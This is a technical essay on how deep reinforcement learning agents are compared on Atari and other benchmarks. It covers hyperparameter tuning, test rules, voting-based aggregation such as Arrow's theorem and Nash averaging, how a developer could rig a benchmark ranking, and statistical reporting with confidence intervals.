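Suppose batch sizes of 4, 16 and 32 (the number of memories per update) rank 1, 2 and 3 on one game and 3, 2 and 1 on another. The ranks differ by 2, 0 and 2. Dividing these differences by 2 gives 1, 0 and 1, and their average, 0.67, is the THC. A THC of 0 means the order never changes, and a higher THC means the hyperparameter probably needs retuning.

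Every THC between the two agents was below 0.5. The scores were highest between games. Obando-Ceron and colleagues concluded that good settings mostly carry over from one agent to the other, but mostly not to a different training length, and not from one game to another.

The THC scores are weak evidence for that comparison. The formula uses only the highest and lowest ranks, so scores tend to rise with the number of rankings. With five values and no ties, unrelated rankings would give an average THC of 0.4 between two agents and almost 1 across 26 games. A score just under 0.5 between agents therefore isn't a sign of agreement, and scores across games would be higher even if settings carried over just as well between agents as between games.

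The detailed results are more convincing. The next table compares the two training lengths.

| Hyperparameter | 100,000 steps | 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward counted | about 10 is best | as few as 1 is best for DER |
| Steps between updates | 1 is best | 6 is much better than 1 |
| Width of the image-processing layers | a quarter of the usual width is worst | a quarter of the usual width is best |
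| Adam's ε | below 0.00015 is best | 0.015 is best |

The frequent updates that helped DER catch SimPLe are thus a handicap in longer training.

Differences between games were just as large. In the long runs, a batch size of 4 was best for DrQ(ε) on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, and worst on nearly all the other games. On Gopher, using one-step returns instead of ten-step returns raised DER's score about 28-fold. A gain that large could easily change which agent wins that game, and if few games are tested, it could also change the ranking by mean score.

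This study ranks different settings of the same agent and doesn't count how often DER and DrQ(ε) swap ranks, though Castro cites it as evidence that the ranking of algorithms depends on training length. The SimPLe paper has a more direct example. SimPLe was well ahead of PPO at 100,000 steps, but PPO had caught up by 500,000.

### A newer optimiser for DQN

The 2015 version of DQN used an optimiser called RMSProp, which adjusts the size of each weight's step based on how large its recent gradients were. A gradient shows which way to change a weight, and how strongly, to reduce the error. Adam does the same but also averages recent gradients to choose the step's direction. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that switching to Adam improved DQN significantly.

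Switching DQN's optimiser to Adam narrowed its gap to later agents such as C51, and the two agents' results overlapped at 200 million frames. C51 and Rainbow both used Adam, so comparing either with the 2015 DQN changes the optimiser and the learning method at once. Separating the two effects requires training DQN and the later agent with each optimiser.

Even "DQN with Adam" leaves the value of ε open. Adam divides each update by a measure of recent gradient size, and ε is a small constant that keeps the divisor away from zero. In the 2024 study, the best ε in long training was 100 times the value that Rainbow and DER normally use. Retuning ε for only one agent could widen or narrow the gap again.

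### Test rules that change the scores

Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat an agent's previous action, can reverse a ranking when one agent relies on memorised moves. Machado and colleagues showed this with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for high-scoring sequences of moves and repeats the best one it has found. The next table gives average scores after 50 million frames, without and with sticky actions.

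| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

When sticky actions are added, the Brute goes from first to last on Asterix and Space Invaders, while DQN's scores hardly change. Sarsa and DQN also swap places on Space Invaders, but Sarsa's lead without sticky actions was smaller than the 86-point standard deviation between its runs.

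Ending a training episode when the player loses a life can teach an agent to avoid dying, but it can also lower the agent's score. Castro tested DQN with and without this rule and found a large effect. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the episode by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium continue it. Two researchers who both use "DQN with default settings" may therefore train it under different rules.

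Frame skipping means the agent chooses an action only every few frames and the emulator repeats it in between. Most tests use four frames per action, but the original 2013 tests used five. With four, 200 million frames contain 50 million decisions, and with five they contain 40 million. In Castro's tests on the Atari-5 games, changing this number or the number of screens the agent sees at once had a big effect on DQN. Castro shows learning curves but doesn't give the size of the effect, and tested no other agent, so it isn't clear whether frame skipping would change a ranking.

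*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* measures the combined effect of several test rules. It scores agents on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%. Rainbow's median was 4.20% based on its published scores, and 2.61% in the 2019 re-evaluation, which used sticky actions, gave no signal when the player lost a life, and made all 18 joystick actions available in every game.

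The drop of 1.59 points is almost as large as Rainbow's lead of about 1.8 points over DQN when both followed the stricter rules. A new agent tested under the strict rules could look much worse than Rainbow just because Rainbow's published score came from easier rules. Those three rules explain only part of the drop, because the new test also averaged scores during training instead of using the best snapshot, and it had only one run for most games.

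The same team varied the maximum length of an episode. They compared Rainbow with Rainbow-IQN, which replaces its distributional component with a newer one.

| Time limit | Median, Rainbow | Median, Rainbow-IQN | Mean, Rainbow | Mean, Rainbow-IQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% | 14.86% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% | 17.09% | 20.18% |
| None | 2.83% | 3.13% | 24.54% | 30.89% |

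Rainbow-IQN leads Rainbow at every time limit, so changing the limit doesn't reverse their order. But Rainbow's median score at 30 minutes equals Rainbow-IQN's at five minutes, so the two would appear tied if one paper tested Rainbow at 30 minutes and another tested Rainbow-IQN at five. Published limits do differ this much: Machado and colleagues used five minutes, and the Rainbow paper used 30.

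A time limit also changes what some games measure. In Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Several strong agents have almost identical published scores because they all reached the limit. Without a limit, scores in such games can differ between agents again, but they can also dominate the mean. Rainbow-IQN's lead in the mean grows from 2.8 points with a five-minute limit to 6.4 with no limit.

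Some of Rainbow-IQN's lead over Rainbow may come from tuning. The team tried four values of one replay setting for Rainbow-IQN on five games, but kept the published value for Rainbow.

### Scoring the best checkpoint

Researchers can test an agent at several points in training, called checkpoints, and score it by its best result. This favours agents whose scores vary more. Suppose two agents both average 1.0 over ten late checkpoints, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4. If the results are independent and follow a bell curve, the agents' expected best scores are 1.15 and 1.62.

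Testing the chosen checkpoint again, as Hessel and colleagues did for Rainbow, removes the effect of luck in the original test episodes, but not real swings in how well the agent plays. In Centipede, Machado and colleagues saw Sarsa reach a high score early and then collapse, while DQN peaked much lower but stayed steadier. They recommend reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes at fixed points, such as 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

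CURL's published lead over DER shows how the choice of scoring method can affect a ranking. CURL adds a training task in which the network learns to recognise differently cropped copies of the same screen. Its reported scores were the best results reached during training, whereas DER's were from the end of training. Agarwal and colleagues rescored DER by its best results and found that the difference in scoring explained most of CURL's apparent gain.

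### How to separate the causes

A fair test would give both algorithms the same chance to find good settings and then compare them on games that played no part in the search:

1. Fix the test rules and the training length for both agents. Tune at the length used in the final test, because the best settings change with it.
2. Divide the games at random into tuning games and held-out games.
3. Try the same number of settings for each algorithm, and choose the group with the best aggregate score on the tuning games.
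4. Keep those settings and compare the algorithms on different subsets of the held-out games.
5. Repeat with other random divisions.

If the winner still changes between held-out subsets, unequal tuning effort is unlikely to be the cause. The chosen settings may still suit some of those games better than others, so a second test should tune both algorithms separately for each subset, again with equal budgets. If the reversal then disappears, the settings probably caused it; otherwise, the algorithms probably have different strengths, at least within the range of settings tried.

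Step 5 matters because tuning on only a few games can be misleading. Asterix and Seaquest were among the five games that Bellemare and colleagues set aside for tuning in 2013. Someone who used just those two to tune DrQ(ε) for long training would pick a batch size of 4, which did worst on most of the 26 games.

Trying the same number of settings for each algorithm doesn't guarantee equal tuning. An algorithm with more hyperparameters needs more trials to cover the same range, and researchers may choose better ranges for an algorithm they know well. Reporting the ranking at several tuning budgets would help, since JumpStart found that the ranking of offline algorithms could keep changing after tuning had produced most of its gains.

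The main obstacle is computing time. Testing two algorithms with 20 groups of settings each, on 26 games with three runs per game, requires 3,120 runs. At the speeds that Obando-Ceron and colleagues report, these runs would take about 250 to 500 days on one graphics processor for Atari 100k, and about 3,000 to 6,000 days at 40 million frames per run. Researchers could then try any division into tuning and held-out games without further training.

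## Is there a way of combining games that gives a stable order?

After tuning and testing their agents fairly, researchers still have to turn a table of scores into a ranking. Social choice theory, the study of how individual votes become a group decision, has dealt with a similar problem since the eighteenth century. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) applied it to agents. Each game counts as one vote, which ranks the agents by their scores in that game, and a voting rule combines the votes into an overall ranking.

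A vote records only the order of the agents, so winning a game by a million points counts the same as winning it by one. The method therefore doesn't need a human reference player, and a single enormous score can't dominate the result.

With only two agents, the usual voting rules all pick the one that wins more games. For DQN and Rainbow, this is sometimes not the agent with the higher mean or median. Rainbow wins more of the hard-exploration games, although DQN has the higher median there, and more games in the 15-game set where DQN has the higher mean. DQN wins more games in the five-game set where Rainbow has the higher mean because of Phoenix.

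Ranking agents by the number of games each wins prevents some reversals on larger sets of games but makes little difference on very small ones. DQN leads on only four of the 54 games with published scores, so it can't win a majority on any set of more than seven. On five random games, its chance of winning a majority is about 0.16%, close to its 0.1% chance of having the higher mean.

### Three rules applied to the same votes

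With three or more agents, voting rules can disagree. The table shows invented results for agents A, B and C on 11 games.

| Number of games | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

**Average rank** gives the same order as the Borda count, which gives an agent one point for every agent it beats in each game. B's ranks average (5 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 11 = 1.82. A averages 1.91 and C 2.27, so the order is B, A, C.

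**Pairwise majority** compares two agents at a time and counts the games each one wins. If A beats B by 7 games to 4, B beats C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5, the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and there is no consistent ranking. An agent that beats every other agent is called a Condorcet winner, and this example has none.

**The Kemeny order** is the ranking that disagrees least with the votes. Each game orders three pairs of agents, which gives 33 pairwise votes in total. The Kemeny order here is A, B, C, which disagrees with 12 of them (four on A and B, two on B and C, and six on A and C). The next best order, B, C, A, disagrees with 14.

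So B wins by average rank, A comes first in the Kemeny order, and pairwise majority has no winner. Kemeny's rule also becomes slow to compute as the number of agents grows. Eight agents can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* describes the method as impractical above about 20 agents.

Real Atari scores can give much clearer results. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to the Rainbow paper's scores for eight agents on 54 games. Rainbow was first and DQN last under every rule, and Rainbow was a Condorcet winner. Seven of the agents stayed in the same order relative to each other under all nine rules. The eighth, A3C, ranged from second to fifth and did best under rules that reward first places. It is the only one of the eight that isn't a variant of DQN. Using the scores from human starts instead of no-op starts left all nine rankings unchanged.

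This agreement is reassuring about the choice of rule, but the experiment didn't test other sets of games. The rankings also varied a lot from game to game, and no two of the 54 games put the eight agents in the same order.

### What a third agent can change

If we remove C from the invented results, A beats B by 7 games to 4 and has the better average rank, 1.36 to 1.64. Adding C back gives B the better average rank, although neither agent's scores have changed. This happens because C finishes between them in the four games that B wins, pushing A down to third, but never in the seven that A wins.

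The Kemeny order has the same problem. C beats A by 6 games to 5 when they are the only agents, but A ranks above C once B is included.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that such problems are unavoidable. Suppose there are at least three agents and two games, and a rule must turn every possible combination of votes into one consistent ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

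- If every game puts A above B, the final ranking does too.
- No single game always decides the final ranking, whatever the results of the others.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each game orders those two.

Average rank and the Kemeny order violate the last condition. Pairwise majority meets all three, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give a real example with language models. The votes come from three measures (accuracy, speed and output length) on a set of world-history questions. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had ranked above. The team found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

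The mean human-normalised score avoids this problem because it uses the size of each difference as well as the order. A's mean lead over B depends only on their own scores and the fixed reference values, so a third agent can't change it. But the order depends on the scale. If researchers instead set 0 and 1 to the worst and best agents' scores in the comparison, a new agent can change the scale and reverse the order of two others.

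### When the votes agree enough

In *Inherent Trade-offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt use Arrow's theorem to argue that the more diverse a benchmark is, the less stable its ranking is. If every game put the agents in the same order, adding an agent couldn't reverse two existing ones under average rank, but a single game would be enough to rank them. Games that test different abilities add more information, but they also produce more conflicting orders, which can allow a new agent to reverse two existing ones.

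Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of votes, but real votes may follow a pattern. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that guarantee a consistent ranking by pairwise majority (the first two require an odd number of votes):

- **Single-peaked votes.** There is a way to line up the agents so that each vote has one favourite and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side.
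- **Group-separable votes.** Any set of three or more agents contains a smaller group that each vote puts either entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Near-agreement.** Any two votes disagree about at most one pair of agents.

They tested these patterns on many combinations of language models and measures, again with the measures as voters. When all the measures were versions of accuracy, the votes were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 99% of combinations. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, only 40% of the individual sets of votes were single-peaked, although pairwise majority still gave a consistent ranking in 81%. The votes conflicted more when the measures were more varied, which fits Zhang and Hardt's trade-off.

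The Atari games don't fit the near-agreement pattern, which allows at most two different orders, because the 54 games gave 54 different orders. They very probably aren't single-peaked either. If they were, only the two agents at the ends of the line could ever come last, but three agents very probably do. The agent with noisy networks scored 0 at Venture, the dueling agent scored 0 at Freeway, and DQN, which is last overall, is very likely last on some other game.

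A clear winner is still possible without any of these patterns, as Rainbow shows. When there is no clear winner, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of agents in which every member beats every agent outside the group. In the invented example, that group contains all three agents. Reporting this is more honest than giving a ranking that depends on the choice of rule.

### Duplicate games and Nash averaging

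Under voting, a skill tested by several similar games still counts several times, because each game adds a vote. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a table in which task 3b is a minor variant of task 3a.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3a | Task 3b | Mean without 3b | Mean with 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
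| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

Adding the variant reverses the whole order by mean score. By average rank, A is first on the original three tasks, but all three agents tie once the variant is added. Another variant with the same order of agents would put C first, so voting delays the reversal but doesn't prevent it.

Some voting rules protect against near-copies of agents, which matters when a comparison includes several versions of DQN. This protection does not extend to duplicate games.

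Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with duplicates. It sets up a game between two imaginary players. One chooses a mixture of agents to get the highest possible score, and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to make that score as low as possible:

maximum over p of the minimum over q of Σ pᵢ × qⱼ × (score of agent i on task j)

Here pᵢ is the share of agent i, qⱼ is the share of task j, and the shares in each mixture add to 1. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own mixture. The equilibrium task shares become the weights, and each agent's rating is its weighted average score. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the shares most evenly.

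For the three original tasks, the weights are 70% for task 1, 30% for task 3a and 0% for task 2. A and C both get a rating of 85.06, and B gets 85.00. An exact copy of task 3a would share its 30%, so the ratings wouldn't change. The variant 3b gets no weight, so it doesn't change them either.

The example also shows drawbacks of Nash averaging. The method gives no weight to Task 2, where A has its largest lead over C, and it gives A and C the same rating. Agents tie for first place whenever more than one has a positive share at the equilibrium, because all such agents must have the same rating.

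Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on 20 agents and 54 Atari games, and the human player tied with the best programs. They concluded that programs score above human level because the suite has too many games that suit current agents. Some weighting of the games does remove the programs' advantage, but the ratings don't show that this weighting is fairer than counting every game equally.

Lanctot and colleagues found that the weights also depend heavily on which agents take part. They applied Nash averaging to the eight agents from the Rainbow paper, then added a human and a random player.

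| Agents | Weights | Tied for first |
|---|---|---|
| Eight programs | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% | A3C, distributional DQN, dueling agent, Rainbow |
| With human and random player | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% | A3C, distributional DQN, human, Rainbow |

Only four of the 54 games count in each case, and only Breakout counts in both. Nash averaging still needs normalised scores. With raw scores, Skiing would get all the weight because its scores are large negative numbers.

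Lanctot and colleagues prefer a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which uses the same mathematics as Nash averaging but replaces scores with majority margins between agents. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of this older rule in a more general form. For the 11 invented games, the rule gives A a probability of 7/11, C 3/11 and B 1/11. These probabilities show the cycle instead of forcing the agents into an order, but duplicate games still count as extra votes.

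### The cost of adversarial weights

Adversarial weights, which are chosen to make the agents' scores as low as possible, are estimates because they depend on the same noisy scores they combine. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the scores can change the equilibrium sharply. For example, Venture gets 9% of the weight among the eight programs, and Rainbow's very low score on it may come from one bad training run.

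Jordan and colleagues measured how much uncertainty adversarial weights added on their 14 small environments. With 100 runs per algorithm and environment, the confidence intervals averaged about 0.183 wide with adversarial weights, compared with 0.150 with equal weights. They concluded that identifying the best algorithm with adversarial weights could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one algorithm was best in every environment.

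If Atari 100k also required 1,000 runs per agent on each game, comparing two agents on its 26 games would take 52,000 runs. At the speed of Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, those runs would take about 19 to 28 years on one graphics processor. Atari may require a different number of runs, but weights that protect against duplicate games need more data than equal weights.

### Reaching a ranking with fewer scores

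*Active Evaluation of General Agents* tested how quickly different methods reach a ranking when each score takes time or money to obtain. In every round, a method picks a game and two agents, receives one score for each agent, and updates its ranking. The eight agents included a human and a random player, and the scores for the 57 games came from bell curves fitted to published means and standard deviations. The table gives the average share of agent pairs in the wrong order over 10,000 rounds.

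| Method | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.8% |
| Elo | 1.1% |
| Nash averaging, online version | 10.6% |
| Average score | 26.0% |

Elo, the rating system used in chess, here treats a higher score in a game as a win. Soft Condorcet Optimization also gives each agent a rating, then adjusts the ratings to reduce disagreement with the observed results. Ranking by average score misordered a mean of about seven of the 28 pairs of agents, while Soft Condorcet Optimization usually misordered none.

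The test favours methods based on ranks, because its "correct" order is the Kemeny order of the 57 games. An average score can give a different order even with unlimited data, which would count as an error in this test. The results show which methods quickly find the Kemeny order, but not that this order is the best one. On artificial data with moderate disagreement between tasks, the average score was among the best methods.

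Another experiment in the paper used a subset of the games, chosen to represent the different orders that the games give and updated as more scores came in. Cutting the suite from 57 games to about 25 raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 1.4% to 4.4%.

### How easily a developer can game the ranking

A developer who knows the tasks can also train a model on some of them to improve its rank. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of tasks each model would have to be trained on to rank first. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else.

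For the mean, the developer should pick the tasks with the most room for improvement. The smallest number that works is the smallest k for which

sum of the k largest possible gains ≥ number of tasks × gap to the leader's mean

A model that trails the leader by an average of 0.15 across 57 tasks needs a total gain of 8.55 to catch up. If it scores 0.4 on each of its 15 weakest tasks, raising those scores to 1 would add 9.0, enough to overtake the leader.

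The table gives the median number of tasks needed across all models. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks. The mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats, averaged over tasks. Without ties, it gives the same ranking as average rank.

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
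| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean was the easiest rule to manipulate on MMLU, but on BIG-Bench Hard it was slightly harder to manipulate than the median and pairwise majority. The mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate on both benchmarks. A leader that beats most models on most tasks has a high win rate, and a challenger can match it only by doing well on nearly as many tasks.

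A single game can affect the mean more on Atari because normalised scores can go far above 1. An agent that reached the maximum score at Video Pinball and played the other 53 games at random would have a mean of about 93, compared with Rainbow's 7.66. Under a voting rule, it would win one game and do badly on nearly all the others.

Choosing how to combine scores means weighing resistance to manipulation against stability when new models are added. HELM, a benchmark suite for language models, originally ranked models by mean win rate. Its new version in 2025 used the mean score instead, partly because win rates depend on which other models are in the comparison.

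### Which games get a vote

Ranking reversals between subsets come from changes to the set of games, whereas Arrow's theorem concerns changes to the set of agents. With average rank, an agent that is first on two separate sets of games is also first on the combined set. The interquartile mean doesn't guarantee this. Rules that always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one can't also guarantee it, unless they can assign probabilities to agents instead of choosing one, as maximal lotteries do. The two requirements conflict only if at least one of the sets has no Condorcet winner.

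Voting also counts a tiny difference in score as much as a large and reliable one, so luck in training can decide a game's vote when two agents are almost equally good. Someone who cares about rare but severe failures would need the scores as well as the order.

No voting rule can make up for a poor choice of games. Any rule that respects a unanimous vote must rank DQN above Rainbow on the four games where DQN wins, and Rainbow above DQN on Atari-5, where Rainbow wins every game. Nash averaging can reweight only the games in the suite.

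## Should results still be reported as one aggregate score?

Readers need more than a ranking to judge a comparison between agents, whichever rule produced the ranking. The researchers who have proposed better reporting all oppose reporting a single score alone. Some want to improve the aggregate, some prefer to look at each game, and some think the field spends too much effort comparing scores.

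### Keep the aggregate and show its uncertainty

Agarwal and colleagues keep aggregate scores but want researchers to add confidence intervals and performance profiles, and to publish the score of every run. Anyone can then calculate a different summary or compare the agents on a different selection of the tested games.

They mainly argue that an average reported alone can make luck look like progress. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, many algorithms published as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the earlier ones. One agent, UCB-DrAC, had a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, which it had supposedly overtaken.

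However, intervals and profiles don't protect against a favourable choice of games. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues showed this in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), using a benchmark in which teams of agents fight battles in the video game StarCraft. They applied the tools that Agarwal and colleagues recommend to published results for four algorithms, with five runs on each of 14 maps. QMIX came out ahead. When they repeated the analysis on six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard, a common mix in published work), QMIX lost its lead over VDN, another of the four algorithms, and VDN seemed to learn faster.

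### Look at each game

Castro, who co-wrote the 2021 paper with Agarwal and colleagues, went further in 2025 and recommended that researchers focus less on aggregate scores and more on individual games. Castro also recommends that they state which games they used for tuning and which for evaluation, ideally with no overlap. They should examine which games a method improves on, whether those games have something in common, whether earlier work found the same pattern, and whether the gains depend on the hyperparameters. Castro wants researchers to test hypotheses instead of claiming "superiority", because the aim is to learn which methods will work on new problems.

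Agarwal and colleagues object that tables of scores become overwhelming with more than a few tasks. A chart that sorts the per-game differences from largest to smallest would solve much of that problem.

A more serious worry is that authors will discuss only the games that suit them. If two agents are equally good, each will still win about 28 of 57 games by luck, so a paper could show ten impressive wins for either one. A complete table would show readers the losses that an average over ten selected games hides. Even with a complete table, researchers can go wrong by choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results, which Patterson and colleagues warn against. If the table suggests that a method helps in maze games, researchers should test that idea on maze games they haven't used yet.

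Reporting games separately also produces more chance findings. With two equally good agents and 57 independent games, an average of 2.9 of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance, and there is a 95% chance that at least one would. A Bonferroni correction makes each interval about 70% wider, and it takes nearly three times as many runs to restore the original width. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, a less strict method that limits the expected share of reported differences that are false.

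Finally, looking at games separately gives up the precision that comes from pooling. If scores vary equally from run to run on every game, the average lead over 57 games with five runs each is as precise as the lead on a single game with 285 runs. For a single comparison, the standard formula for the number of runs each agent needs is

runs per agent = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a σ of about 5 percentage points. With that σ, detecting a gain of 5 points requires 16 runs per agent, 3 points requires 44, and 2 points requires about 99.

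Patterson and colleagues describe a compromise in which researchers group environments that share a property and report one result for the group. For example, five runs on each of seven exploration games give 35 scores per agent. The group still has to suit the research question, because a method such as an exploration bonus can raise scores on these games but lower them on others.

### Ask why a method works

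Jordan and colleagues argue that rigorous benchmarking often requires too much computation to be practical. Agarwal and colleagues report that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games already take over 1,000 days of processor time. Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation as influential papers have typically used. Even then, researchers could not tell from a benchmark why an algorithm did well.

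They propose putting more effort into scientific testing, which means controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Their example is a small maze with four rooms and two goals. The nearer goal is ten steps from the start and worth 5 points, and the other is 17 steps away and worth 10. They compared two ways of exploring:

- A bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried in its current position.
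- Restarts, which begin new episodes in positions the agent has rarely visited.

The team tested whether exploration improves an agent's behaviour everywhere or only along its usual route. They ran each method 100 times and measured how far the agent's behaviour was from the best possible across all positions. Both methods helped over a larger part of the maze than ordinary learning did, and restarts helped most. Unexpectedly, no method came close to the best possible behaviour everywhere.

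Another experiment varied the size of the bonus. With a small bonus, the agent tended to settle for the nearer goal. With a very large one, it practically ignored both goals until the bonus had shrunk. A benchmark that used one bonus size would have shown only whether that size worked.

The same approach could show whether noisy networks caused Rainbow's very low score at Venture. It would take 40 training runs on that game, 20 with noisy networks and 20 without, whereas comparing two agents on 57 games takes 570 if each agent is trained five times per game.

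One reply to the objection that more runs take too much computation is that faster simulators make them practical. *CRAX*, a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every baseline 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% interval was the mean score plus or minus about 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. But on the hardest tasks, it was still plus or minus about 30% after 20 runs, because some runs failed to learn anything useful.

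Another objection is that a result from a small maze may not hold for a large neural network playing Atari. Jordan and colleagues would therefore keep benchmarks to check that an idea also works outside the controlled experiment. Papers could make weaker claims from these checks, which would then need fewer runs.

Patterson and colleagues similarly argue that the research question should determine the design. Testing on more environments isn't automatically better. If the question is whether a new way of sampling memories helps, researchers can add it to two existing agents and compare each with its original version. It doesn't matter which improved agent beats the other. Patterson and colleagues cite John Hooker, who wrote in 1995 that it would be absurd to base structural engineering entirely on competitions between finished bridges.

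Some people need to know which agent is the best general choice, and a controlled experiment on one mechanism can't show that. Patterson and colleagues accept that large comparisons are useful for this, but see them as separate studies that not every paper about a new algorithm has to include.

### One task or an average of 57?

A practitioner usually has one task, and the agent with the best average may not be the best for it. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* tested how much this matters for ten offline algorithms on 57 robot and control datasets. The team built a program that recommends three algorithms for a new dataset, based on features such as how the recordings were made and how long the episodes are. They compared its choices with the three algorithms with the highest overall means. For each test, they left out every dataset from the same family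 of environments.

| Result | Top three overall | Recommended three |
|---|---|---|
| Share of datasets where the best algorithm is among the three | 47.4% | 63.2% |
| Average score lost by choosing from the three | 0.091 | 0.030 |

The overall ranking missed the best algorithm more than half the time, but someone who tried its top three lost only 0.091 on average on the normalised scale. The recommender also falls back on the overall ranking when it has fewer than 35% of a dataset's features. An aggregate is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows little about a new task, but results from similar tasks are usually a better guide when they exist.

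The team recommends testing on as many datasets as practical and listing all of them. Papers should report a score for each dataset and separate results for important groups, such as human and scripted recordings, alongside the interquartile mean (IQM), the optimality gap and their uncertainty. But rankings are noisier in smaller groups. Only four of the 57 datasets contain recordings from clones, so winning in that group is weak evidence of performing best on clones in general.

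### A fuller report on two agents

Most of these proposals can be combined. Suppose agents A and B each have five runs on eight games, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 from run to run on every game. The invented results are:

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | +1.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The next table summarises this comparison and, beside it, Rainbow's lead over DQN in the published no-op scores.

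| What to report | A and B (invented) | Rainbow and DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of games | the team named all eight before training and tuned on others | the 54 standard games with published scores |
| Games each agent leads | 4 and 4 | 50 and 4 |
| Lead in mean score | 0.20 | 5.33 |
| 95% interval, games fixed | 0.07 to 0.33 | unknown, with one run per game |
| 95% interval, games resampled | −0.29 to 0.69 | 2.2 to 8.5 |
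| Random subsets that reverse the order | 27% of four-game sets | about 0.1% of five-game sets |
| Lead with any one game left out | −0.03 to 0.29 | 4.4 to 5.4 |

The last row comes from removing each game in turn. With n games,

lead without a game = (n × lead on all games − difference on that game) / (n − 1)

A's lead of 0.20 and the interval with games fixed make it look clearly better than B. The rest of the report shows that the lead depends on game 1. Without that game, B is slightly ahead, and B also has the higher mean on 19 of the 70 possible sets of four games. A very probably has the higher mean on these eight games, but there is little evidence that it would on others. (With so few games, the interval for resampled games should be even wider than the one in the table.)

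Rainbow's lead, by contrast, doesn't depend on any single game, not even Demon Attack, where it is largest.

The per-game results for A and B also need care because they involve eight comparisons. The 95% interval for each game extends 0.37 on either side of the difference, so games 1, 2 and 8 seem to have clear winners. After a Bonferroni correction, the intervals extend 0.52 on either side, and only game 1 has a clear winner.

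None of these calculations requires more training once the scores exist. Rliable, the software that Agarwal and colleagues released with their paper, can already resample the tasks if the user turns on the "task_bootstrap" option. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends a similar method for agents that operate computer programs, because intervals computed by resampling only repeated attempts greatly understate the uncertainty.

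### How many papers follow this advice?

Some of these practices have become routine. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, uses five runs and calls the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals the "community accepted way" to get statistically significant results. But such an interval doesn't make a result significant, and it doesn't account for the choice of games.

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) is more open about that choice. It compares its agent with earlier ones on 49 Atari games because only those games have published scores for all the earlier agents. It also reports results for all 56 games the new agent played, and states that the choice between the two sets changes the headline score by 21 percentage points.

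Jordan and colleagues counted the types of experiment in 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference. They found benchmarking in 131 papers (91%) and scientific testing in 51 (35%).

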